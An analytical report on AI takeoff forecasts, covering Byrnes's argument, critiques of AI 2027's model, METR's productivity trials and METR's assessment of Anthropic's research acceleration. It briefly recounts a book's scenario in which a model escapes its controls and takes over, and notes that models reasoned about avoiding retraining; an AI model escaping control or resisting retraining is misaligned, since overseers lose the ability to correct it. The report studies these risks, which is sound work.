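Self-improvement has almost no role in Byrnes's forecast. He thinks that the new kind of AI will be easy to improve, so its abilities would leap even if research went no faster than before, and the leap would be nearly over by the time the AI could do excellent AI research. In terms of Bostrom's ratio of effort to difficulty, people who expect language models to set off an explosion think instead that AI is hard to improve, but that the effort going into it will rise faster than the difficulty.

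Byrnes argues that brain-like AI would not go through a long stretch of mediocre versions. Language models become useful early because they imitate what people have written, and for the same reason they struggle to go far beyond it. A brain-like AI would have to start from nothing, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned board games without human examples. Most of the work would be in reaching the level of a skilled person, and going further would take little more than extra training. Brain-like AI would also have to compete with language models, and few people would use it or pay for it until it could do something language models can't.

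One answer, suggested by Christiano's 2018 argument, is that developers could use the algorithm's speed, scale and ability to be copied to make up for its weaknesses before it reaches human level. Byrnes replies that a smooth take-off needs a specific obstacle that lets the new method do impressive things but keeps it short of superintelligence after hundreds of person-years of work, and he can't think of one.

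The history of language models is a problem for Byrnes's argument, because a simple core didn't lead to a short development. A short guide can explain their basic design, but turning it into today's systems took many years of engineering. In a note added in July 2026, Byrnes answered that the long series of improvements to language models is partly an illusion, and that the real part comes from their dependence on data and computing power, which a brain-like AI would not share. This answer is consistent, but it relies on the properties of an algorithm that nobody has found.

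Developers might also combine the new method with imitation or existing language models. A weak version could then be useful long before it surpassed people on its own, which would make the take-off smoother.

Two kinds of AI can have a lot in common even if they are called different paradigms. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* treats the history of AI as an evolutionary tree, with branches at neural networks in the 1950s, modern deep learning around 2010, the Transformer in 2017 and models that reason step by step in 2024. AGI might branch off from the line of today's models at any of these points. If it keeps deep learning and replaces only the Transformer, it can still use the same chips, much of the same code and many of the lessons that labs learn about training, but Byrnes's scenario requires AGI to branch off much earlier than that.

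### The book and its critics

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, and that humanity "only gets one shot" at making it safe. In the book's central story, a company called Galvanic lets its new model, Sable, think for sixteen hours overnight. Sable works out how to escape its controls, and within months it is taking over the world.

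Collier's *More Was Possible* (2025) objected that this depends on a fast take-off, which the book hardly argues for. She counted two sentences about it in the introduction. She wrote that progress had been quick but had followed fairly predictable trends, and that AI had spent plenty of time between a "village idiot" and Einstein, a range Yudkowsky once expected it to cross almost at once. She argued that if progress stays continuous, even at high speed, people can learn from weaker systems and will get more than one attempt. Yudkowsky replied that his arguments don't depend on a fast take-off.

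In comments on a later defence of the book, Clara Collier conceded that her language had been too strong. She no longer claimed that the book's argument needs a classic intelligence explosion, but she maintained that it needs "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the decisive AI and earlier systems, because otherwise what researchers learned from controlling those systems should help with Sable.

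A defender answered that Sable differs from its predecessors only in degree. It has three technical improvements, about as many as one could name between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and the book points out that models had reasoned about avoiding retraining as early as 2024. Sable is the first that is clever enough to succeed. On this reading, people can learn something from an AI that tries to take over and fails, but they gain no experience with one that can succeed.

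The philosopher Will MacAskill, another critic, thinks the risk of a takeover is serious but far from certain, and that researchers can learn a lot by testing models in many situations. Defenders of the book objected that nobody can test an AI in the one situation that matters, where it really could take over. They also said the authors consider current safety work insufficient, not irrelevant. MacAskill asked how anyone could be so confident that it would be insufficient, given that researchers will also have help from AI systems close to AGI.

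The threshold in this exchange is the power to take over the world, which an AI could first reach at any pace of research, even if progress is perfectly smooth. Evidence that AI already speeds up research therefore doesn't refute Yudkowsky and Soares, but it does support Collier on continuity, since useful weaker systems came first.

But the same evidence weakens part of her case that continuity is reassuring. Suppose it would take four years at the old pace to get from an AI that would try to take over and fail to one that would succeed. If research runs four times as fast, people have one year to study the failures. MacAskill's best guess is that fully automating AI research would bring three to five years of progress in one year, so those four years of progress could also happen in about a year. Weaker systems would still provide warnings, but researchers would have to learn from them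 very quickly.

### When early acceleration would not carry over

Of these scenarios, Byrnes's is the one in which AI research could speed up for years without bringing the decisive system any closer. For that to happen, several things would have to be true at once:

- Existing AI gives little help to the people who are looking for the new method.
- Existing AI doesn't find the method by itself.
- The money, chips and software that the AI industry accumulates are of little use for it.

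Byrnes's estimate of the computing power makes the last condition easier to accept, because larger data centres add little if one graphics card is enough. But it also makes the first condition harder to accept. He says the search is mainly researchers experimenting with toy models and publishing the results. Such work needs few chips, so a shortage of compute for experiments, which limits the gains from extra labour at a large lab, would hardly slow it. If AI doubled the researchers' speed, a search that would otherwise take 15 years would take seven and a half. If AI could help with only a fifth of the work but did that fifth instantly, the search would still end three years early.

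Byrnes expects language models to remain research tools in the same class as code libraries and search engines. That could be right if the search depends on a rare idea and almost everything else is already quick. One of his examples of such an idea is the framework for causal inference by the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others, which was simple but came only after decades of confusion. Faster coding would probably have done little to speed up its discovery, but an AI that could propose and criticise theories might have helped more.

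Byrnes also answers that he hardly minds if language models do find the new method, because he is concerned with what happens afterwards. He thus accepts that the discovery could come earlier, but the take-off could still be very sharp, provided that weak versions of the new AI are useless and developers can't usefully combine it with language models. People would then see research accelerate for years and still get little warning of the final jump.

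Rapid progress in language models could even make that jump look sharper. Byrnes's two-year period begins when the new method first does valuable work that language models can't. As language models improve, the new method has to be more capable before anyone notices it, which leaves less time between that moment and superintelligence.

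## 2025: the dispute over how much acceleration comes before automated coding

Aschenbrenner expected little help from AI before it could do a researcher's whole job, and Forethought mostly left that period out of its models. *AI 2027*, a scenario published by a group of forecasters in April 2025, estimated the acceleration in that period. In the scenario, AI already makes algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast in early 2026, a year before it can do all of the coding. In the ten months after publication, critics found mistakes in the supporting model, METR found that AI tools slowed some experienced programmers down, and the forecasters concluded that they had overestimated the early acceleration.

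### A multiplier for each stage

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, that trains each of its models to help build the next. It expresses AI's help as a multiplier on algorithmic progress. At 1.5x, OpenBrain's algorithms improve 50% faster than they would without AI. Overall AI progress speeds up less than algorithmic progress does, because *AI 2027* attributes about half of past AI progress to algorithms and half to more computing power.

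| Date in the scenario | OpenBrain's AI | Algorithmic progress | Overall pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1, a fast coder that needs close management | 1.5x | 1.25x |
| January 2027 | Latest version of Agent-1 | 2x | 1.5x |
| January 2027 | Agent-2, almost as good as the best research engineers | 3x | 2x |
| March 2027 | Agent-3, a superhuman coder | 4x | 2.5x |
| August 2027 | Further improved AI | 25x | 13x |
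| September 2027 | Agent-4, better than any human at AI research | 50x | about 26x |

The last column is simple averaging; the authors themselves round the March figure to roughly 2x.

Agent-3 gives OpenBrain the equivalent of 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each working 30 times as fast. This raises the multiplier only from 3x to 4x, because the company is now limited by a shortage of chips for experiments and by its AI's weak research taste, rather than by coding. Research taste is the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. As the AI acquires it, the multiplier climbs from 4x to 50x in six months.

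The scenario starts gradually and ends steeply, like Davidson's simulations. Government officials in the story react slowly because a 2x or 3x speed-up is easy to dismiss as the equivalent of good personal assistants.

In a note added in November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues explained that they had considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, which is different from expecting it by then. Their median dates ranged from 2028 to 2035, according to the AI Futures Project, the group that produced the scenario.

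### How the model fills in the middle

The scenario's dates draw on a model in *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), which forecasts when AI companies will have a superhuman coder. They define this as an AI agent that finishes coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer, and that the company can run in 30 copies for every human research engineer using 5% of its computing power. The definition does not require the agents to decide what to study.

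Their simpler method extends the trend in time horizons, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that AI can complete:

1. Start at 15 minutes, the longest tasks that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, completed 80% of the time.
2. Double this every 4.5 months. In some simulations, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.
3. Stop at the time horizon a superhuman coder would need. Lifland guessed ten working years and Jurkovic six weeks.
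4. Add about four months for the AI to become cheap and fast enough, and subtract about one because companies have better models than the public does.
5. Shorten the result to allow for AI's help with research along the way.

Getting from 15 minutes to ten working years takes about 16 doublings. These take 73 months in total if every doubling is the same length, but 37 months if each is 10% shorter than the one before.

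Lifland put more weight on a second method. It starts with AI that matches the best people on RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks, and adds the time needed to overcome its remaining weaknesses, such as trouble with large codebases or vague instructions. His median guesses add up to about 42 months at the 2024 pace of progress. Step 5 then applies as before.

For that last step, the forecasters needed to estimate how much AI speeds up algorithmic progress today and how much a superhuman coder would. Jurkovic guessed that chatbots and coding assistants had made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster. For the superhuman coder, Jurkovic's median was 5.5x (range 2x to 20x) and Lifland's was 8.5x (range 2.5x to 40x). They thought that when AI reached the best human level on RE-Bench, researchers might be 50% more productive but algorithms would improve only about 15% faster.

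The published model interpolates between the starting and ending multipliers, with the multiplier rising exponentially with the share of the distance covered. If it starts at 1.1x and ends at 8.5x, it is 3.1x halfway. Because computing power keeps growing at its old rate, progress that would take 60 months at the old pace still takes 31.

When one reader switched this step off in the second method, Lifland's median moved from the end of 2028 to March 2031. Yet the forecasters had no measurements on which to base the shape of the curve.

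### titotal runs the curve backwards

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model. In one test, titotal extended the multiplier curve back in time and compared it with what had already happened. The curve fell to about 0.6 in 2022, which would mean that AI tools were slowing research by 40% that year, since the multiplier compares research with and without AI. The curve also implied that progress had become about two-thirds faster between 2022 and 2025, far more than Jurkovic's own guess of 3% to 30%. By titotal's calculation, a curve of this kind that passed through 1 in 2022 and 1.1 in 2025 would reach only 1.17 by the time a superhuman coder arrived.

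The forecasters replied that the code contained a bug. They had meant to interpolate only the part of the multiplier above 1, on the intuition that going from a 10% speed-up to 20% is about as hard as going from 100% to 200%. The code had interpolated the whole multiplier instead. The two curves begin and end at the same values, but they differ widely in between:

| Share of the distance covered | Multiplier, published code | Multiplier, intended version |
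|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1x | 1.1x |
| 25% | 1.8x | 1.3x |
| 50% | 3.1x | 1.9x |
| 75% | 5.1x | 3.5x |
| 100% | 8.5x | 8.5x |
| *Time to cover 60 months' worth of progress* | *31 months* | *39 months* |

In the forecasters' simulations, fixing this bug delayed the median arrival date of a superhuman coder by nine months. Fixing everything that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had found moved Lifland's median under the time-horizon method from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

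The corrected curve fits the past much better, but the forecasters had to estimate the past too, by averaging six people's guesses about how much earlier models had helped with research. The comparison therefore shows that their opinions are consistent with one another, which is useful but much weaker than a test against data.

titotal also objected that the model squeezes the timeline twice. Some simulations already assume that each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last, and the model then speeds everything up again for AI's help. Lifland and Jurkovic had partly justified the shrinking doublings by pointing out that time horizons had recently grown faster. If AI's help caused some of that growth, they were counting the same effect twice.

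Another odd consequence of shrinking doubling times is that the time horizon becomes infinite on the same date whether it starts at 15 minutes or 15 nanoseconds. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one is 10% shorter, infinitely many fit into 45 months. The forecasters answered that doublings should also be slower for an AI with a very short time horizon, so nobody should change the starting horizon without also changing the doubling time. They added that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, so the trend must eventually bend upwards.

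That argument is sound if such an AI is possible, but it doesn't show when the bend begins, and neither do METR's 11 data points. titotal fitted two curves to them about equally well, and by 2030 one reached an infinite time horizon while the other reached a few months. The forecasters agreed that many curves fit, but defended the model as better than intuition alone.

### What happened when METR timed programmers

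Meanwhile METR had been trying to measure how much AI helped developers. From February to June 2025, it paid experienced open-source developers $150 an hour to take part in a randomised trial. The developers described each task in advance, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for it, and the developers recorded how long the work took. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% (METR, 2026). The developers believed that AI was speeding them up (Bowley, 2026, *METR's developer productivity research*).

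This was a problem for anyone who thought AI research was already accelerating, because if AI made good programmers slower, it was hard to see how it could be making algorithms improve 10% faster. But maintaining open-source software differs from research at an AI lab, where people write a lot of short-lived code for experiments and know the tools unusually well. The result most weakened evidence from self-reports, such as the researchers' estimates that a coding assistant doubled their productivity, which Forethought had used to argue for early acceleration.

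METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, keeping 10 of the original developers and recruiting 47 more. The developers submitted over 800 tasks from 143 software projects. With AI, tasks took an estimated 18% less time for the original developers, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more, and 4% less time for the new recruits, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside analysis, estimated the overall speed-up at 6%. The speed-up was 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and 25% for the developer who gained most.

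METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for pay, and METR had cut the pay to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

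Leaving out even a few tasks of that kind can hide a large effect. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Nine take two hours each with or without AI, and the tenth takes two hours with AI and 20 without. All ten take 20 hours with AI and 38 without, so AI almost doubles the developer's speed. If the developer holds back the tenth task, the trial finds no effect. But the developer might never have attempted the 20-hour task without AI, in which case AI's help was worth less than the 18 hours it saved.

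It had also become unclear how many hours developers should record, because some worked on something else while an AI agent was busy. One developer completed none of the tasks for which METR had forbidden AI.

After the second trial, it was therefore no longer safe to assume that the slowdown of early 2025 still applied, but the trial did not establish how large the speed-up had become. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the new data suggest "material acceleration", a stronger claim than the estimates alone can support, since both intervals include zero. METR bases its confidence largely on interviews and on the developers' refusal to give up their tools. Bowley warns against presenting the trial as proof of an 18% productivity boost.

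### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced both of its earlier methods with a single model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* divides the future of AI research into three stages.

1. **Automating coding.** The model extends METR's time-horizon trend until it reaches an Automated Coder, an AI that could replace a leading company's whole coding staff. A company with this AI and no human coders would work as fast as one with its human coders and no AI. At that point the company would as soon lose its engineers as its AI coding tools.
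2. **Automating research taste.** AI gets better at choosing and interpreting experiments until it matches the best human researcher. It is then a Superhuman AI Researcher and can do all of the research.
3. **Self-improvement.** AI researchers improve AI until it reaches superintelligence or the gains run out.

Most of the early acceleration in this model comes from better coding, which lets a company run experiments faster, though limited computing power shrinks the benefit as coding improves. Better research taste also helps by getting more out of each experiment.

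The model adjusts the time-horizon trend for a possible slowdown in the growth of chips and staff, which would slow the trend, and for AI's help with research, which would speed it up. Most simulations also assume that doublings get easier as time horizons grow longer.

With Lifland's settings, the model gave late 2030 as the median date for an Automated Coder. He moved his forecast to mid-2032 to allow for errors in the model and a possible shortage of training data. Kokotajlo's settings gave 2029, and he added a year. He wrote that he still intuitively favoured earlier dates but trusted the model more.

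The new model also made the final stage less explosive. In the April 2025 version, each doubling of AI's speed-up after full automation took about 30% less time than the one before. In the new model, if better research taste were the only source of improvement, each doubling would take 20% longer than the one before in the median case. In 38% of simulations, however, the doublings still got faster.

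### Where the five years went

With Lifland's median settings, the new model put the superhuman coder in December 2031, whereas the model behind *AI 2027* had put it in January 2027. The AI Futures Project attributes the five-year difference to four changes:

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| New estimates, mostly of how time horizons grow | about 1 year |
| Less help from AI before the superhuman coder | about 2 years |
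| Slower growth in computing power and staff | about 1 year |
| Limited computing power for experiments | about 1 year |

The two years in the second row arise because the old model left out some of the diminishing returns to software research and gave AI systems less capable than the superhuman coder too large a multiplier. The interpolation bug caused about half of the excess in the multiplier, and an optimistic choice of curve caused the rest. The limit on experiments in the last row also weakens early acceleration.

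Only about 0.6 years of the five-year delay came from new evidence that time horizons at 80% reliability were growing more slowly than Lifland had expected. Nearly all the rest came from changes to the model and its assumptions, so the delay mostly shows how sensitive the date was to how the forecasters modelled the period before automated coding.

The size of the shift also depends on which forecasts one compares. The old model gives January 2027 if doublings of the time horizon get easier and September 2028 if they don't. Measured from the later date, the shift is little more than three years. Lifland had also corrected the treatment of diminishing returns in May 2025, which added 13 months to one method's forecast and eight to the other's, but the December comparison starts from the uncorrected April version.

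The forecasters' personal views moved less than the model's forecast did. In April, Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2030, three years later than the old model's date. By December, his median was mid-2032 for an Automated Coder, a somewhat easier target. Several newspapers misreported the change, and the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* tried to correct them.

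### Why a permanent 2x uplift does not double the pace for ever

The most instructive mistake in the April model concerned diminishing returns. In the model, if AI permanently doubled a company's research effort, software permanently improved twice as fast. That would happen in reality only if each improvement were as easy to find as the last.

Suppose instead that software doubles in efficiency every year, and that each doubling takes twice as much research as the one before. The company has kept up by doubling its research effort every year. In the growth equation that Davidson used, which Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* attributes to a 1995 paper by the economist Charles Jones, this means setting both exponents, φ and λ, to 1. (The returns to software research, r, are then also 1.)

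Let software efficiency be 1 today. Without AI's help, it will be 2^t after t years. Now AI arrives and permanently doubles what the researchers get done. In this example, a unit of research always adds the same absolute amount to efficiency, so every future addition is twice as large as it would have been:

S(t) = 1 + 2 × (2^t − 1) = 2 × 2^t − 1

The pace is the growth rate of S divided by its old growth rate:

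pace = (2 × 2^t) / (2 × 2^t − 1)

| Years after AI's help begins | Software without AI | Software with AI | Pace | Lead over no AI | Software in the old model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2x | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 1.33x | 7 months | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 7 | 1.14x | 10 months | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 15 | 1.07x | 11 months | 64 |
| 5 | 32 | 63 | 1.02x | almost 12 months | 1,024 |

The pace doubles at first, but the company soon reaches harder problems that it would otherwise have faced later. Its researchers are still twice as productive, but the harder work offsets that gain. In the long run the company ends up one doubling, or one year, ahead. In the old model the lead grows by a year every year, and after five years software is 16 times as good as in the corrected version.

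More generally, if software had been doubling every year, a permanent uplift of u gains a total of

r × log₂(u) years

If r is 1, a 1.5x uplift gains seven months in total, and a 4x uplift gains two years. With Davidson's estimate of 1.25 for r, the 2x uplift would gain 15 months instead of 12.

This weakens the case for early acceleration without refuting it. A fixed uplift brings AGI forward by a fixed amount, but even a year or two is a lot if AGI is five years away. The uplift is also unlikely to stay fixed as AI improves. If it starts at 1x (no speedup) and doubles every year, on top of the company's usual growth in research, progress reaches 1.6x its old pace after one year and 1.9x after two, then levels off at 2x. Keeping progress at twice the old pace therefore requires the uplift to keep doubling every year.

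A single measurement of uplift therefore isn't enough to predict a date. Halving the remaining years because AI doubles research effort repeats the old model's mistake. But assuming that the speed-up will fade may be equally wrong if AI is quickly becoming more helpful.

### A model without full automation

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and its forecasts depend heavily on some of them. Changing only the rate at which doublings of the time horizon get easier can move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. In February 2026, METR researcher Thomas Kwa proposed a simpler model with eight parameters in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. Kwa's model doesn't use time horizons, and it never has AI automating all of the research.

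Its main equation gives the growth rate of software efficiency, S:

(1/S) × dS/dt = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(−β)

L is human labour, C is computing power and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People concentrate on the remaining tasks, so Amdahl's law gives a labour uplift of 1/(1 − f). The exponents α and ζ set how much research gains from extra labour and extra computing power, and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. The share f rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, approaching but never reaching 100%.

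Kwa assumed that AI could do between 25% and 50% of the tasks in January 2026, which gives a labour uplift of 1.33x to 2x. The median simulation reaches 99% automation in 2032. By 2035, research output is typically 300 to 3,000 times its starting level, even though people still do a small part of the work.

Little of that growth comes from automation. With Kwa's middle values, α is about 0.2, so a 2x labour uplift raises research output by only 15%, and the 100x uplift that comes with 99% automation multiplies it by 2.5. Most of the rest comes from computing power, which Kwa assumed would grow 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly afterwards.

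A simple extrapolation gives nearly the same date. Kwa assumes that at the start of 2026 software efficiency was growing fivefold a year, so effective compute was growing 13-fold. With middle values for the other parameters, going from 37.5% automation to 99% takes about two million times as much effective compute. If growth continued at 13-fold a year, AI would reach 99% in the autumn of 2031, slightly before the model's median. In Kwa's simulations, software improves very fast, but at a gradually falling percentage rate. Automation mostly makes up for harder problems and slower growth in chips, and progress would slow down much more without it.

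Kwa's model therefore doesn't closely resemble either picture. Partial automation helps from the start, as in the gradual picture, but it doesn't produce a visible surge in the pace of progress. AI also never takes over the last task, so the leap that would follow doesn't happen.

Some of this follows from the assumptions. To be cautious, Kwa assumed that automated tasks can't make up for a shortage of the others and that AI gets no separate boost from research taste. In the AI Futures Model, superhuman taste drives the fastest take-offs, so leaving it out removes the most likely cause of a late surge. A less cautious assumption is that computing power can replace labour without limit, which means infinitely many chips would produce infinitely fast progress with the same staff. The AI Futures Project considered this implausible and made its own model less favourable to computing power.

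Kwa concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hit a wall or people deliberately slowed it. His own model gives this limited support because it doesn't treat research taste as a separate skill, so it can't show when AI will match the best researchers. It does show that a forecast of the early 2030s doesn't require much early acceleration if the number of chips keeps multiplying.

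Both models still start from a guess about how much AI was already helping. Kwa suggested estimating it from controlled trials, records of AI agents' work and the reports of lab employees. Kokotajlo wanted a good study of coding uplift every six months, so that forecasters could extrapolate to the point where AI makes every engineer ten times as productive. He thought this would be a much better trend to rely on than time horizons, but the data didn't exist.

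## 2026: measuring the acceleration inside AI companies

Only the AI companies had the data that Kokotajlo wanted. They published more of it during 2026, and METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic. In November METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI had caused most of the increase. Anthropic kept most of the strongest evidence secret, so outsiders can check only part of the case.

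### A safety case that left out partial automation

Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR reviewed the argument in May and concluded that the report did not adequately support it. METR objected, among other things, that Anthropic had overlooked that AI might substantially speed up AI R&D before automating all of it. A company that watches only for full automation could develop dangerous models before its safeguards are ready.

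Anthropic had also surveyed its staff about how they used the model. METR thought the answers were little help in judging the risk because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and the framing was poor. METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons. Tests of Opus 4.6, including METR's own, suggested that the model could not do R&D in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported it automating any of them. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR repeated the criticism and noted that Anthropic relied heavily on non-public evidence, such as internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. Anthropic's argument also didn't cover Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model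 from April.

### The 2x threshold

The version of Anthropic's safety policy that took effect in July 2026 does deal with partial automation. According to Cotra, the policy treats AI progress as dramatically accelerated when two conditions hold:

- Anthropic observes or expects its overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to AI R&D.
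- The increase is plausibly due to AI automating that research, and not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

A company can meet both conditions while people still do an essential part of the research. It also only has to find it plausible that AI caused the speed-up, not prove it. The hard part is choosing the baseline, because comparing against an unusually slow period exaggerates the speed-up.

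Anthropic's next risk report, published in August, covered events up to 15 July. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company wrote in the report that Claude produced a "large majority" of the code it merged and that AI made its research significantly faster, though it did not yet believe the research was going twice as fast.

The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a central estimate just below 2x, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low, though it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97x. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". This suggestion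 is fair, because the uncertainty in any such estimate is far larger than the gap between 1.97 and 2.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

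One of them was an unreleased system that the report calls Model 2. Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it scored 62.8% on a test of how well AI could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview. He also thought that a month had become a long delay between the events and the report. If the pace of progress has doubled, a month now brings as much progress as two months did before.

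In early November, Anthropic said in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment of Anthropic, concluded from METR's findings that the company had already met it.

### Counting code and rating research

In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were merging eight times as much code per day as they had between 2021 and 2024. Anthropic called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real productivity gain. AI may write longer code than people do, and writing code is only part of research.

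Kwa (2026) estimated how much a researcher's total output rises if they produce eight times as much code, assuming the code is as good as before and no wordier. Under every standard economic model he tried, coding agents alone made researchers more than twice as productive. This was his own opinion, and others at METR disagreed.

A simple version of this kind of calculation treats research output as a weighted geometric average of code and everything else, which lets people partly replace one with the other. If s is the share of research time that used to go on coding, and the other work stays the same, then

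labour uplift = 8^s

If the amount of code rises eightfold, the labour uplift is 2.8x when s is one-half, 2x when s is one-third, and 1.5x when s is one-fifth. If some of that code is padding and useful code has only quadrupled, the uplift falls to 2x when s is one-half and 1.6x when s is one-third. An eightfold increase in code can therefore accompany a fairly modest labour uplift and an even smaller rise in the pace of progress.

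In a September post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic tried to measure research more directly. It estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI R&D work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work that Claude led. The ratings came from Anthropic's own models, so they might overstate AI's contribution.

If Claude had done that 26% instantly and had no part in the rest, Amdahl's law would give a labour uplift of 1.35x. The real uplift could be smaller, because supervision takes time, or much larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead. So we can't calculate the pace of research from the share that AI leads. Growth in that share is more informative, provided the raters applied the same standard throughout, because a lasting acceleration requires AI's help to keep growing.

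Anthropic also tested research judgement, the skill that *AI 2027* predicted would matter most after coding. At difficult points in real research sessions, the company compared Claude's choice of next step with the human researcher's. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time in April 2026. This is an improvement in a skill that counts of code don't measure. But picking the next step in a project is easier than deciding which project to start, and a few difficult moments may not represent a researcher's usual work.

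### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR could not simply run another controlled trial because too many developers refused to work without AI, as Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explained in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Instead, METR looked at whether a company's models were improving faster than before.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's work on Anthropic's data, which a team equal to two and a half full-time staff carried out from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal records of benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. METR disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer,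 and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work.

METR got much more access than outsiders normally do. According to a passage from the assessment, quoted by Mowshowitz, this included measurements from different stages of training, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts for a future model. METR neither asked to use the unreleased models nor used them. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and midway through the assessment it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

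Most of the team concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3x or 3x.

METR's comparison differs slightly from the one in Anthropic's policy, which uses the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If Anthropic had made unusually slow progress before late 2025, a doubling by METR's measure could fall short of the policy's threshold. If AI was already helping a good deal in that period, METR's baseline is too high and its measure understates the acceleration.

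News reports tended to drop the words "on well-specified tasks". The summary of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) makes the broader claim that Anthropic is developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

### From test scores to a pace

The part of the evidence that outsiders can examine is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Such an index combines many benchmarks into one score, so that researchers can compare models that took different tests. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) explains how this works for a similar index of mathematical ability. It gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty b, along with a number a for how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. It then chooses the values that best fit the test results,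 using

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

When a is 1, a model answers correctly half the time if its ability equals the question's difficulty, and 73% of the time if its ability is one unit higher. Epoch AI then rescales the scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, scores 150.

METR found that Anthropic's scores on AECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR's graph shows the newer trend at about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 for the older one.

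METR's 95% confidence interval of 1.5x to 2.8x covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include, as Brinsa points out. When METR varied its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1x to 2.9x, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

These assumptions matter so much because ability has no natural unit. Suppose a model improves from solving most easy tasks to solving most medium ones, and later to solving most hard ones. Which improvement is larger depends on how far apart the scale places easy, medium and hard tasks. Measuring progress in effective compute would avoid part of this problem, but Anthropic redacted METR's estimates of algorithmic progress.

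The benchmarks are also becoming too easy. If a is 1 in the formula above, a model five units above a question's difficulty answers correctly 99.3% of the time, and one six units above it 99.8% of the time. A few mislabelled questions could hide that difference. The newest models, which determine the recent slope, are the most likely to reach this range.

When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4x. METR suggested that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have understated their ability, which would make the later rise look too steep. Another explanation it offered is that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case 1.4x could be too low.

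Estimates from Anthropic's data had been rising before METR's report. Mowshowitz notes that the document released with Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before the report, put the acceleration at 1.5x or more, and one for a Haiku model put it at about 1.7x. Adding newer internal models raised the estimate to 1.9x. One would expect this rise if the acceleration is lasting, but all these estimates share much of the same data and the same problems of scale.

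### What Anthropic removed

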